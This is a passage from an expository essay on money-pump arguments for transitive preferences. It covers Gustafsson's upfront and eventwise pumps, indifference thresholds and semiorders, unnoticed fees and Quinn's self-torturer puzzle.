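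If its preferences were transitive, the agent would not pay the cent. Suppose it valued the paperclip, like the pen, at 4 cents more than the penny. It would still take the paperclip and 1 cent at the last offer, but it would have no reason to accept either earlier offer, so it would decline both and finish with a paperclip and an extra cent.

The added cents work only if they break the agent's ties. Gustafsson, who makes options slightly worse instead of slightly better, relies on the same assumption, and he acknowledges that it is a special case of transitivity, which he is trying to defend. He therefore gives another way to turn ties into strict preferences, using gambles. Three gambles on tomorrow's weather could have these prizes:

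| | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | pen | penny | paperclip |
| Gamble 2 | penny | paperclip | pen |
| Gamble 3 | paperclip | pen | penny |

If it is sunny, gamble 1 gives a pen and gamble 2 gives a penny, and in any other weather their prizes are equally good. The agent should therefore prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2. Similarly, it should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3, which gives a worse prize if it rains, and gamble 3 to gamble 1, which gives a worse prize if it is cloudy. Its strict preferences among the gambles form a cycle, so the trader can use the gambles in the upfront scheme. Here Gustafsson assumes only that an agent prefers a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in some event that could happen.

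### Can the agent trust itself to choose well later?

Before the upfront scheme, Wlodek Rabinowicz had proposed another pump that worked against agents with foresight. In his version, the trader repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in total. Refusing once no longer lets the agent keep what it has, and backward induction leads an agent with strict circular preferences to accept all three offers. But this reasoning requires the agent to predict what it would do after turning down offers that it should have accepted. An agent that has just chosen irrationally may have good reason to doubt that it will choose rationally next time.

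Rabinowicz thought his version was too short for this to matter, since only the last offer could follow a mistake. Dougherty pointed out that this is wrong, because an agent that wrongly refused the first offer would already have made a mistake by the second, when it would still have to predict its choice at the third.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem, because in the upfront scheme every offer that backward induction tells the agent to accept also ends the dealing. They then need to assume only that the agent chooses rationally, and expects to go on doing so, as long as it has made no mistakes. If the agent could reach the third offer without a mistake, it would accept that offer. At the second offer it would therefore know that declining leads to the paperclip and 1 cent, which it likes less than the penny and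 2 cents. Declining the second offer would then be a mistake, so the agent can't reach the third offer without making one. Similarly, if it could reach the second offer without a mistake, it would accept that offer, so at the first one it would know that declining leads to the penny and 2 cents, which it likes less than the pen minus a cent. Declining the first offer would therefore also be a mistake, so a rational agent with these preferences must pay at once.

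Dougherty's own solution doesn't need backward induction. His agent, Jones, prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. She has a pint of each. A seller announces that he will offer strawberry for vanilla plus a small payment, chocolate for strawberry, and vanilla for chocolate. Jones wants to make each trade whatever she does about the others. If she expects to make the last two, for example, refusing the first would leave her with two pints of vanilla, one of chocolate and all her money. Accepting it would leave her with one pint of each and slightly less money, which she prefers because she likes a pint of strawberry better than a pint of vanilla plus the payment. She therefore makes all three trades and ends up with the ice cream she began with and slightly less money.

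As Dougherty admits, this works only if Jones ranks the flavours the same way however much ice cream she has, and if one decision does not influence the next. It cannot exploit someone whose preferences are cyclic for single pints but become transitive once she has two. The upfront scheme can exploit her too, because she never has more than one of the goods at a time.

An agent could try to protect its pen by deciding at the start to refuse all three offers and sticking to that decision. Gustafsson replies that at the last offer the agent still prefers the paperclip and 1 cent to the pen, and that an earlier plan is no reason to act against this preference. If the agent stops preferring the paperclip and the cent, it is safe, but only because it has given up the preferences the argument is meant to discredit. Gustafsson's reply depends on his principle that a rational choice should consider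 only what is still possible, not how the agent got there. Someone who thinks past plans can give reasons will reject this principle, and for them the upfront scheme is not conclusive.

### Why it does not matter whether such traders exist

Gustafsson's test of preferences requires only that such a trader be possible. How much real people lose to such traders is a separate question for experiments and market data. In *Why conditionalize?*, a course handout he wrote in 1972, the philosopher David Lewis explained what an agent's failure in a test of this kind reveals. He was discussing Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Lewis remarked that there aren't many "sneaky Dutchmen" around, and that anyone who sees one coming can refuse to do business. The problem with being open to such a loss, he argued, is that "you have two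 contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction", which he thought irrational whether or not it is risky.

Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, applies Lewis's remark to money pumps but doubts that circular preferences always involve a defect of this kind. In an earlier paper, Gustafsson had removed the trader and asked the agent to choose once from all three options. Whichever it chose, it would prefer another. Levy objects that preferences between pairs do not settle what someone prefers when all three options are available. In an example he borrows from John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He also prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because refusing to go would seem cowardly. Offered all three, Maurice can happily choose Rome, since nobody will think him a coward for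 going there.

The agent with the pen can also make a satisfactory choice from a pen, a paperclip and a penny, because it prefers neither of the others to the pen. But it doesn't have Maurice's excuse, since a paperclip is the same thing to it whatever else is on offer, and it still values a single exchange in two different ways. It would value exchanging the penny directly for the pen at 4 cents, but if it made the same exchange by way of the paperclip, it would value each of the two steps at nothing.

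## Must an indifferent agent accept a free trade?

To take 2 cents from the agent with the pen, the trader relied on it to make two swaps it was indifferent about, the pen for the paperclip and the paperclip for the penny. The agent's preferences don't require it to make them. On the usual rule of choice, an agent may take an option if and only if it prefers no other available option. The agent prefers neither the pen nor the paperclip to the other, so it may swap or keep what it has. In 1977 Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser described taking an option in this position as "picking" rather than "choosing".

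Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with every step. In a non-forcing pump, every step is rationally permitted, but at least one is not required. The trades with the pen are a non-forcing pump for an agent that considers one offer at a time.

Suppose the agent tosses a coin whenever it is indifferent. Half the time it keeps the pen, and the trader has merely sold a pen for a penny and 2 cents. A quarter of the time it takes the paperclip and keeps that, so the trader has sold a paperclip for the same price. The agent gets its penny back and finishes 2 cents poorer only in the remaining quarter of cases. An agent that always keeps what it has when two options are tied never completes the round. Gustafsson finds non-forcing pumps implausible as ways to exploit anyone because the trader may end up making an ordinary exchange, which need not benefit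 him or harm the agent.

This also weakens the argument for readers who do not care whether the trader makes a profit. The loss is supposed to show a fault in the agent's preferences, but if those preferences allow it to respond to the offers without a loss, the agent can keep them and add a rule for ties, such as never swapping back towards something it has just paid to get rid of. Gustafsson acknowledges that such extra requirements, which do not conflict with the agent's preferences, might block a non-forcing pump.

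He still thinks the agent has gone wrong somewhere if it makes all three trades, because it has knowingly paid a penny it could have kept. He argues that a series of choices can be irrational only if one of the choices, or the preferences or beliefs behind them, is irrational. But a defender of the preferences can reply that the mistake was to give up the pen, since an agent that looks ahead would keep it. To show that the preferences themselves are at fault, the trader needs a scheme in which the agent cannot avoid the loss by looking ahead.

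### Paying the agent to make the free swaps

The usual fix is to make the agent want every trade. In *Money pumping*, Armstrong suggested adding "a tiny trinket" to each trade the agent is indifferent to, and getting the trinkets back later. In the pen example, the trader could raise his fee to 3 cents and give the agent a cent for each of the other two swaps. The agent would still pay the fee, because it prefers the pen to the penny by 4 cents.

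| Trade | Good the agent now has | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | penny | $1.00 |
| Penny and 3 cents for the pen | pen | $0.97 |
| Pen for the paperclip and 1 cent | paperclip | $0.98 |
| Paperclip for the penny and 1 cent | penny | $0.99 |

The trader now makes only 1 cent a round, but an agent that considers each offer separately has a reason to accept all three. In general, if the trader charges a fee f for the trade the agent wants and pays a bonus b for each of n swaps between tied goods, he makes f − nb a round, so he profits as long as b is less than f/n. With a fee of 3.9 cents and two bonuses of 0.1 cents, he would make 3.7 cents a round, almost the whole 4 cents.

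Armstrong thought that in most situations this removes the difference between a pump in which the agent wants every trade and one in which it is indifferent to some. He still distinguished the two because there are "odd preference systems out there".

### When a dollar does not break a tie

Like the cents in the upfront scheme, the repair works only if an agent who is indifferent between two options will prefer one of them once a cent is added to it. This assumption is a special case of transitivity. Gustafsson objected in 2010 that a defence of transitivity cannot assume this, because many of the people it is meant to persuade would deny it.

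His example there was a choice between holidays. Someone is indifferent between a trip to Florida and a trip to California. If the trader adds $1 to the Florida trip, she prefers it to the same trip without the dollar, but she may still be indifferent between it and the trip to California. The two holidays differ in so many ways that a dollar doesn't settle the matter. (In his 2022 book the trips are to Austin and Boston, and the dollar is a charge.)

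Suppose the Florida and California trips stay tied for her even when up to $100 is added to either one. She has the Florida trip, and the trader charges her 50 cents to exchange it for the same trip plus $1. If she then swaps that package for the California trip, and the California trip for the plain Florida trip, she ends up with her original holiday and 50 cents less. But she may refuse either swap. To ensure that she accepts both, the trader would have to add more than $100 to each, which is far more than the $1 at most that she would pay for the first exchange.

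Logic alone does not rule out such preferences. Messerli and Reuter treated the step in a related argument as a matter of logic, since equal things can replace each other in any comparison. Raleigh replies in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that two options can be equally good without being the same thing. The claim that equally good options can replace each other in every comparison is a substantial assumption, and it already implies the disputed case of transitivity.

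It is also unclear whether she is really indifferent. Anyone who accepts transitivity will say that she has a preferential gap between the trips, while anyone who accepts completeness will say that the trips are tied and her preferences are not transitive. Raleigh points out that we can't tell from her preferences between the trips which axiom to give up, because one can argue from either to the failure of the other. An orthodox decision theorist would keep both axioms and deny that a fully rational person could have these preferences.

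Gustafsson replies in the book that if a $1 charge doesn't break a tie, the tie has the same problem as a preferential gap. He has a separate money pump against gaps, and he says a variation of it would work against an agent with such a tie. The dispute is then about that pump's assumptions. He also gives an argument that doesn't require any bonus or fee to break a tie.

### Boxes of balls and lotteries

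An earlier argument of this kind, by Schumm in 1987, uses boxes that each hold a red, a green and a blue ball. There are three balls of each colour. Within each colour, the buyer is indifferent between balls 1 and 2 and between balls 2 and 3, but prefers ball 1 to ball 3. The balls can go into the boxes like this:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | ball 1 | ball 2 | ball 3 |
| Box 2 | ball 2 | ball 3 | ball 1 |
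| Box 3 | ball 3 | ball 1 | ball 2 |

Box 2's red and green balls are as good as box 1's, and its blue ball is better, so the buyer should prefer box 2 to box 1. Likewise, the buyer should prefer box 3 to box 2 for its green ball, and box 1 to box 3 for its red ball. These preferences among boxes form a cycle of strict preferences, although the buyer's preferences among single balls contain no such cycle, so the trader can charge for every exchange without offering any bonus.

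The argument requires the buyer's preferences to be intransitive in the same way for all three colours. Sven Ove Hansson objected to this requirement in 1993, and Gustafsson agreed. Schumm's trader cannot exploit someone whose preferences are intransitive for red balls but not for green or blue ones. The buyer must also judge the boxes colour by colour, without caring how the balls look together.

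Gustafsson's 2010 argument, which the gambles on tomorrow's weather illustrated, replaces the three colours with three events, so that a single set of intransitive preferences can do all the work. Let A be the Florida trip with $1, B the California trip and C the plain Florida trip. The woman is indifferent between A and B and between B and C, but prefers A to C. The trader sets up three lotteries:

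| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | A | B | C |
| Lottery 2 | B | C | A |
| Lottery 3 | C | A | B |

The argument relies on what decision theorists call a dominance principle, the same assumption used in the gambles on the weather. It also requires that the choice of lottery not affect which event happens. The woman prefers lottery 2 to lottery 1 because they are tied in events 1 and 2, but in event 3 lottery 2 gives her A instead of C. Similarly, she prefers lottery 3 to lottery 2 because of event 2, and lottery 1 to lottery 3 because of event 1.

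Her strict preferences form a circle, so the trader can use the upfront scheme on her and charge 50 cents for each exchange. If she pays 50 cents to move from lottery 1 to lottery 2, she will be 50 cents better off in event 3. In the other two events she will still be indifferent between the prizes, because a difference of a dollar or two between the holidays does not matter to her.

If the three events are equally likely, her preferences among the lotteries look strange. Each lottery gives her a one-in-three chance of each prize, so she is paying 50 cents to exchange one set of chances for an identical set. An agent with a utility function would never do this, because the three lotteries would have the same expected utility. Gustafsson can take this as further evidence against her preferences. But she could keep her preferences among the prizes and give up the dominance principle, saying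 that only the prizes and their chances matter to her. She would then have to be indifferent between lotteries 1 and 2, even though lottery 2 can never give her a worse prize than lottery 1 and might give her a better one.

That seems a high price, though some defenders of intransitive ties may be willing to pay it.​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​

### Does the dominance argument cover every agent?

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle for the sake of discussion and questions whether the trader can always find suitable lotteries. He notes that the principle is widely but not universally accepted. Everyone accepts the weaker version, which requires one lottery to be better in every event, but it can't be used against an agent with ties.

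Mongin's milder objection is that the trader cannot decide which events the agent considers possible. If she is certain that event 1 will not happen, she no longer has a reason to prefer lottery 1 to lottery 3, and the circle is broken. Mongin calls the remaining ordering well behaved, but it is still not transitive, because she prefers lottery 3 to lottery 2 and lottery 2 to lottery 1, while lotteries 1 and 3 are tied in both of the events she thinks possible. The trader could also look for other events, and he needs only three that she considers possible.

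Mongin's main objection is that an agent's preferences may depend on which event happens. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633 metres) and Gran Paradiso (4,061 metres) for a year from now. If the climber is in excellent shape by then, he will find all three equally dull, and if he is in mediocre shape, he will find them equally horrendous. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair shape. Even then, he will be indifferent between Monte Rosa and either of the others, because he can only tell climbs apart when they differ enough. If the prizes depend on his fitness, he strictly prefers one climb to another in only one event, and the trader needs at least three such events to build a cycle of strict preferences.

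Mongin objects to the obvious answer, which is to let a roulette wheel with red, blue and green areas decide the prize, assuming the climber does not care about colours. He replies that the climber's fitness is still uncertain, so there are nine possible states, one for each combination of fitness and colour. The event "red" therefore contains states in which the climber's preferences differ, and he has no definite preferences given red.

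This reply does not seem to work, because the dominance principle applies directly to the nine states. In the six states where the climber's shape is excellent or mediocre, all the prizes are tied. The other three states combine fair shape with red, blue or green, and in each of them he prefers Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso. That gives the trader the three strict preferences he needs, so the lotteries form a circle again. An agent could escape only if his feelings about the prizes changed with the colour of the wheel, like those of Mongin's superstitious gambler, and with the outcome of any other device the trader might use. Mongin is right that the argument does not cover every conceivable agent, but the exceptions are more unusual than his climber.

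### What the later versions assume

Gustafsson's book presents two arguments for transitivity that cover ties. The souring argument breaks the ties by making options slightly worse, and the eventwise argument uses the three lotteries. Both end with the upfront scheme and share its assumptions: the agent looks ahead, every strict preference is worth some fee, a rational choice depends only on what is still possible, and preferences are at fault if even one possible situation would make an agent knowingly pay for what it could have kept for free. Both also assume completeness, which Gustafsson defends separately, because transitivity can fail when the agent can't compare two of the options. Neither argument needs completeness to rule out circles like the one with the pen, where the agent can compare every pair.

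The book's third argument has a more limited conclusion, that strict preferences are transitive. The agent in it prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. It owns A, and the trader offers it a series of choices: pay a small fee to keep A, swap A for B, swap A for C plus a bonus, or finally swap A for C alone. At the last offer, the agent might take C or keep A. Gustafsson argues that it should therefore accept the previous offer of C plus a bonus, since declining could leave it with something worse and cannot bring it anything better. The agent prefers B to C plus a small enough bonus, and it prefers A minus a small fee to B, so it pays at the start.

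| Argument | What it is meant to rule out | What it assumes about tied options |
|---|---|---|
| Souring | all failures of transitivity | a fee on one of them makes it worse than the other |
| Eventwise | all failures of transitivity | an agent prefers a lottery that is at least as good in every event and better in a possible one |
| Strict preference | failures among strict preferences only | a bonus on one of them does not make it worse than the other |

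The last assumption in the table is the easiest to accept, and the woman with the two holidays satisfies it. But an agent that is sure it would keep A at the final offer may see no reason to settle for C with a bonus. The argument also fails against the agent with the pen, for which the paperclip is tied with both the pen and the penny. Once the trader adds a bonus to the paperclip, the agent may prefer it to the penny as well as to the pen, and then it will refuse the penny.

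The eventwise argument is the best of the three for the pen case because it applies there without assuming any part of transitivity. Gustafsson concedes that it has a drawback. He later uses transitivity to defend independence, and the dominance principle in the eventwise argument may already assume part of independence. He thinks the souring argument is better in that respect.

### Free swaps between goods that are truly tied

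Free swaps do not make an agent with transitive preferences worse off. Suppose it ranks a pen, a paperclip and a rubber band as equally good. If a trader offers free exchanges among them, the agent has no reason to accept or refuse, so it may end up with any of the three. It will have paid nothing and will hold an item as good as the one it started with. If the trader adds a cent to each offer to get the agent to swap, the agent gains a cent from the trader each time.

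Accepting a free swap doesn't set the agent up for a later loss either, because it would refuse to pay even a cent to swap back. But if the woman with the holidays swaps Florida for California and the trader offers Florida back for $1, she is indifferent again and may pay a dollar for the trip she started with.

The transitive agent could still end up with goods that sell for less. If a pen sells for $2 and a paperclip for 1 cent, the trader gains $1.99 at market prices when the agent swaps its pen for his paperclip. But an agent that likes money and could easily sell the pen would not have been indifferent between the two. If it can't sell the pen, or has no use for the money, it has lost nothing it cares about.

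## What if the fee is too small to notice?

An agent that has a paperclip, and is indifferent between it and a pen, won't pay any fee to swap, because having the pen and slightly less money is worse than keeping the paperclip. This assumes that the agent notices the fee. A trader might charge too little for the agent to notice, or take the fee in another form, such as by offering a pen with slightly less ink. The swap then looks free, and an agent that makes free swaps between equally good things may accept such offers repeatedly.

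Economists saw that limited perception was a problem for the theory of preference before anyone described a money pump. Suzuki (2010), in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*, names the economist W. E. Armstrong, writing in 1939, as one of the first to argue that indifference is not always transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, gave the most famous example. A drinker who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five is offered 401 cups. The first contains one cube, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. She can't taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so she is indifferent between each cup and the next. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

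"Indifferent" has a weaker meaning here than in the standard theory. The drinker is indifferent between two cups whenever she prefers neither, even if one is slightly closer to what she likes. So when she is indifferent between two cups, slightly improving one may not make her prefer it.

### Preferences with a threshold

Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. In the simplest version, each option x has a utility u(x), and the agent has a threshold δ, its just-noticeable difference. It prefers x to y exactly when

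u(x) > u(y) + δ,

and is indifferent when the two utilities differ by δ or less. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for a finite number of options, an agent's preferences fit this formula if and only if they meet three conditions:

- It does not prefer any option to itself.
- If it prefers w to x and y to z, then it prefers w to z or y to x.
- If it prefers w to x and x to y, then for any other option z, it prefers w to z or z to y.

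The last condition is easiest to see on a number line. If the agent prefers w to x and x to y, then w and y are more than two thresholds apart, so no z can be within one threshold of both.

For the same reason, strict preference is transitive in a semiorder. If u(x) is more than δ above u(y), and u(y) is more than δ above u(z), then u(x) is more than 2δ above u(z). Indifference is not transitive, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Suppose the coffee drinker notices a difference only if it is more than half a cube. Then she is indifferent between the first cup and each of the next fifty, but prefers the first cup to the next one after that.

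Each trade that such an agent strictly wants raises its utility by more than δ, so no series of these trades can return it to its original good with less money. To profit from a round trip, a trader needs the agent to make at least one trade while indifferent. The trader can't make the agent strictly want every trade by offering an extra cent, because the agent won't notice the cent.

### Two goods worth 10 and a fee of 0.4

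Suppose a pen and a paperclip each have a utility of 10, and the agent's threshold is 1. The trader offers one swap after another, each for a fee worth 0.4 utility.

| Swaps made | Utility of what the agent has | Loss since the last swap | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | | |
| 1 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 8.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 0 | 0.4 | 10 |

An agent that compares each offer only with what it has now never sees a loss of more than 0.4, so it has no reason to stop. After 25 swaps, its fees add up to what the pen was worth to it. An agent that compares each offer with its starting point makes two swaps and refuses the third, which would leave it 1.2 worse off than when it began.

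The second agent can never lose more than its threshold, although a trader who charges smaller fees can get closer to that limit. With a fee of 0.1, the agent makes ten swaps, loses 1 in total, and refuses the eleventh. But the limit holds only while the agent measures its losses from the same starting point. If the trader comes back a week later and the agent treats its current holding as the starting point, he can take up to 1 again.

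Both agents lose only because they accept trades they are indifferent about. An agent that keeps what it has unless it prefers the offer never pays a fee of this kind, but it would also turn down a swap that came with a bonus worth 0.4. An agent that tosses a coin whenever it is indifferent loses money about half as fast as one that always accepts. The threshold model does not determine which of these policies the agent follows.

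Foresight can also protect the agent. Suppose the trader announces that he will offer three swaps and that any refusal ends the dealing. If the agent makes the first swap, it might make all three, because it would be indifferent each time. It could then finish with 8.8, which it likes less than 10, and it could not finish with anything better. Gustafsson defends a rule of precaution that makes it irrational to choose an option if permissible choices might lead from it to something worse than the alternative and it can't lead to anything better. An agent that follows this rule refuses the first swap. The rule would not protect the agent if the trader announced only two swaps, since a total loss of 0.8 is still below its threshold.

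It also matters whether the agent knows about the fee. If the trader hides it, he profits from the agent's ignorance, like the broker with the uninformed client, and there is no money pump in the strict sense. If he tells the agent that every swap costs 0.4, the agent can refuse, whether or not it would have felt the loss. It will keep swapping only if it gives the fee no weight because it can't feel the difference. Ignoring a difference one can't feel is easier to defend for coffee, where taste may be all the drinker cares about, than for money, which she wants for what it buys later.

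### A noticeable fee that does not break the tie

A threshold can also leave an agent indifferent between two items even after subtracting a fee it notices from one of them. Suppose the pen is still worth 10, the paperclip is worth 9.5, and the fee is worth 1.1. The agent prefers the pen to the pen minus the fee, which is worth 8.9. But it is indifferent between the paperclip and the pen, and also between the paperclip and the pen minus the fee.

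Gustafsson considers this kind of tie as exploitable as a preferential gap. Suppose the agent has the pen and can either keep it or go on to choose between the paperclip and the pen minus the fee. If it goes on, it may take the pen minus the fee, since it doesn't prefer the paperclip. It has then paid a fee it notices for a pen it could have kept. The result is the same whether the agent is indifferent between the paperclip and the pen minus the fee or unable to compare them.

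An agent that follows the rule of precaution keeps the pen. Gustafsson's pump against gaps, the Precaution Money Pump, is longer and is designed to work even on such an agent.

However, the scheme can also exploit a tie only if the tie survives a noticeable fee on either good. Gustafsson assumes that if an agent remains perplexed after a fee is attached to one good, she will remain perplexed when it is attached to the other instead. This is plausible for someone choosing between very different holidays, but it is false of an agent with a single threshold. The paperclip minus 1.1 is worth 8.4, which is 1.6 less than the pen, so the agent prefers the pen. Other numbers would not help the trader, because the second condition for a semiorder implies that an agent who prefers the pen to the soured pen and the paperclip to the soured paperclip must also prefer the pen to the soured paperclip or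 the paperclip to the soured pen. Gustafsson's argument therefore seems to work better against someone torn between Florida and California than against someone whose only limitation is that she doesn't notice small differences.

### Telling two cups apart with a third

Gustafsson also describes an indirect comparison that would help an agent detect small fees. Suppose a drinker has three cups of coffee, with one, two and three lumps of sugar. She can't taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can tell one lump from three. She can therefore distinguish the first cup from the second, because the first tastes different from the third and the second doesn't.

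The same method works for Luce's 401 cups if the drinker notices differences of more than half a cube. She can taste that the fifty-second cup is sweeter than the first but can't tell it from the second, so the first must contain less sugar than the second. With enough such comparisons, she could put all 401 cups in order. An agent with a pen could likewise find out that its first swap cost it something by comparing its old and new holdings with something worth 8.8. The old holding, worth 10, is noticeably better than that, but the new one, worth 9.6, isn't.

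The agent could also work out the fee without a third good. After three swaps, it notices that it is worse off than when it began. If the swaps were all alike, each must have cost about a third of the difference. An agent that concludes this has a reason to refuse the next swap, even though it still can't feel the fee.

### The self-torturer

Gustafsson's coffee drinker could instead have strict preferences that form a cycle. Suppose she wants to eat less sugar, so she prefers the smaller amount whenever she can't taste a difference, but she prefers three lumps to one because she has a sweet tooth. She then prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one. Because these preferences are strict, the dean's upfront scheme works on her, and no rule about ties can prevent it.

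*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a person with preferences of this kind whose reasons look much harder to reject. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and neighbouring settings are so close that he can't feel the difference between them. Every week he may try out the settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He may then leave it there, or move it up by one and receive $10,000. He can never move it down.

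At every setting he seems to have a good reason to go up one more, since he will feel no worse and have $10,000 more. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million, but he is in so much pain that he would give it all back to turn the device off. If someone offered to turn it off for slightly more than $10 million, he would accept and end up back at setting 0 with less money than he started with. The added pain works like an unnoticed fee, but each step also brings him a benefit he strictly wants, so he can't escape by refusing trades he is indifferent about.

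Many philosophers think it is obvious that he should do roughly this: move the dial up at least a few times, collect a lot of money, and stop before the pain gets too bad (White 2015, *The Problem of Self-Torture*). It is harder to explain why he may stop at a particular setting when the next one seems better, and what he would be doing wrong if he never stopped.

### Does one of the steps hurt?

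Defenders of transitivity reply that the steps cannot all be harmless. If the man has a utility function and ranks setting 1,000 below setting 0, then at least one step must have lowered his utility. For this reason, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, argued that Quinn was wrong. They suggested that the man describe his pain each time he tries a setting and then count how often he uses each description. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, illustrate the idea with a man who says "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time at one setting and 4% of the time at the next. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting and weigh it against the money.

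Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, go further and argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. If each setting on the dial felt exactly like the one before, the last would feel exactly like the first. They compare the man to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts. It generally can't register small changes, but as the voltage slowly rises, the reading must at some point jump from 0 to 1. So limited perception doesn't imply that steps of a certain size always go unnoticed, though they take Luce to have claimed that it does.

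They do accept that two settings can be indistinguishable when compared only with each other. Someone who switches between settings 750 and 751 might report "very great pain" half the time at each. But if he went straight to each of them from 0, he might report it 49% of the time at 750 and 51% at 751. Comparing each setting with 0 shows a difference that switching between them does not, much as the third cup does for the coffee drinker.

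Finding a particular step this way would take a lot of testing. The man would need around 30,000 reports at each setting to distinguish 3.7% from 4% with any confidence. But he doesn't have to test every step. If setting 1,000 is not worth $10 million to him, then the thousand steps cost him more than $10,000 each on average, and he can learn roughly where the steps that cost him most are by comparing settings that are far apart.

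Someone could accept all this and still argue that every step is worth taking, because a tiny increase in expected pain is nothing compared with $10,000. Voorhoeve and Binmore think this reasoning comes from a shortcut that Amos Tversky found in experiments. People often ignore a respect in which two options are similar and decide on the basis of one in which they differ more. Suppose an employer scores three job applicants for intelligence and experience:

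| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 4 | 2 |

The employer ignores differences of one point and, when both differences are larger, chooses by intelligence. She therefore chooses X over Y and Y over Z on experience, but Z over X on intelligence. Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that the shortcut saves effort and that real people use it, but they argue that a rational person would revise her preferences once she saw their consequences. The same argument applies to an agent that accepts every one-cent fee because a cent is nearly nothing.

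Tenenbaum and Raffman are not satisfied by the statistical reply. They say that the man might care only about how he feels at the moment, and that even if he would describe the next setting differently on other occasions, this does not show that he feels a difference now. They also compare him to a smoker who thinks no amount of pleasure from smoking would make up for lung cancer, but who always prefers to have the next cigarette. If each cigarette is equally enjoyable and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, the smoker faces the same choice every time, so there is no point at which smoking one more stops being worthwhile.

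An orthodox theorist can answer that the smoker in this case must decide whether every cigarette is worth the risk or none is. Many people will find that too strict, since it rules out the moderate smoker who enjoys a few and stops. The answer is more convincing for fees, because they add up exactly. An agent that knows each swap costs 0.4 and gains it nothing has no reason to make even one.

### Stopping without a best place to stop

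Other replies accept the man's preferences and propose ways for him to stop. The most common is that he should decide in advance on a reasonable setting and stick to it. Quinn himself took this view, as did Michael Bratman, who argued that the man should keep to his plan because he can expect to regret abandoning it. Similarly, the agent that compares every offer with its starting point refuses to lose more than a fixed total.

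White objects that this can't explain what is wrong with a man who never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week, and ends up at setting 1,000. He has not broken any plan, but he has surely gone wrong. To the reply that his mistake was failing to plan, White answers that another man might also make no plan but stop in good time, and so avoid the main mistake.

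Tenenbaum and Raffman explain this without relying on plans. The man has a vague aim, which is to live a life relatively free of pain. No single step determines whether he achieves it, just as no particular hour of typing is essential to writing a good book. He can therefore act irrationally over the whole series even though none of his choices is irrational on its own. They add that if it is ever rational to pursue a vague aim, he must sometimes be allowed to refuse the money for the sake of that aim, even where taking it would be better in an isolated choice.

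This explanation conflicts with Gustafsson's view that an irrational series must contain an irrational choice, unless the agent's preferences or beliefs are at fault. In *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that the explanation fails for the self-torturer and for most other vague projects. The sorites is the ancient puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, and Elson thinks that if such cases merely repeat this puzzle, they give no reason to revise the theory of rational choice. White finds the explanation incomplete and suggests judging the man's choices by the plans it would have been reasonable for him to make at the start, whether or not he made them. This covers the man who never planned, but it also makes his past choices relevant to what he should do now, which conflicts with Gustafsson's principle that an agent should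 consider only what is still possible.

### When noticing is a matter of chance

A sharp threshold is a simplification. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) explain in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* that psychologists define a just-noticeable difference as the smallest increase that a person detects at least a certain proportion of the time, typically 75%. An agent may therefore sometimes notice a fee below the threshold. If it notices a particular fee one time in five, and each occasion is independent, the chance that it misses the fee ten times in a row is about 11%.

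Luce proposed a different model in 1959, in which the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to its utility. Suppose the agent has the pen, worth 10, and can swap it for a paperclip, also worth 10, for a fee of 0.4. It accepts with probability 9.6/(10 + 9.6), or about 49%. The trader collects about 0.2 per offer on average, even though the agent is slightly more likely to refuse.

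In *Threshold Luce Rules*, Horan (2018) points out a weakness in each of Luce's models. The 1956 model does not specify what the agent does when it can't tell two options apart. The 1959 model does, but it also predicts that the agent will sometimes choose something much worse. If the fee were worth 5, the agent would still accept a third of the time.

Horan combines the two. The agent first eliminates every option it can clearly see is worse than another, then chooses among the rest with probabilities proportional to their utilities. With a threshold of 1, the agent still accepts the 0.4 fee about 49% of the time but never accepts a fee of 5. This explains the unnoticed fee more naturally, because the agent sometimes accepts by mistake and needs no policy of accepting trades when it is indifferent. The trader can keep offering swaps as long as each fee is below the threshold. Over ten offers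 he can expect to collect about 2, twice what he could take from an agent that compared every offer with its starting point.

### Which fees are easy to miss?

The dollar in the paperclip example is large enough that the reader noticed it at once. An agent that keeps accounts would probably notice much smaller fees too, because it can count single cents, add up a hundred of them and compare the total with its opening balance. An agent that ignores cents can still detect the difference they make. It has chosen to ignore that difference, and it can change its mind when the total becomes large.

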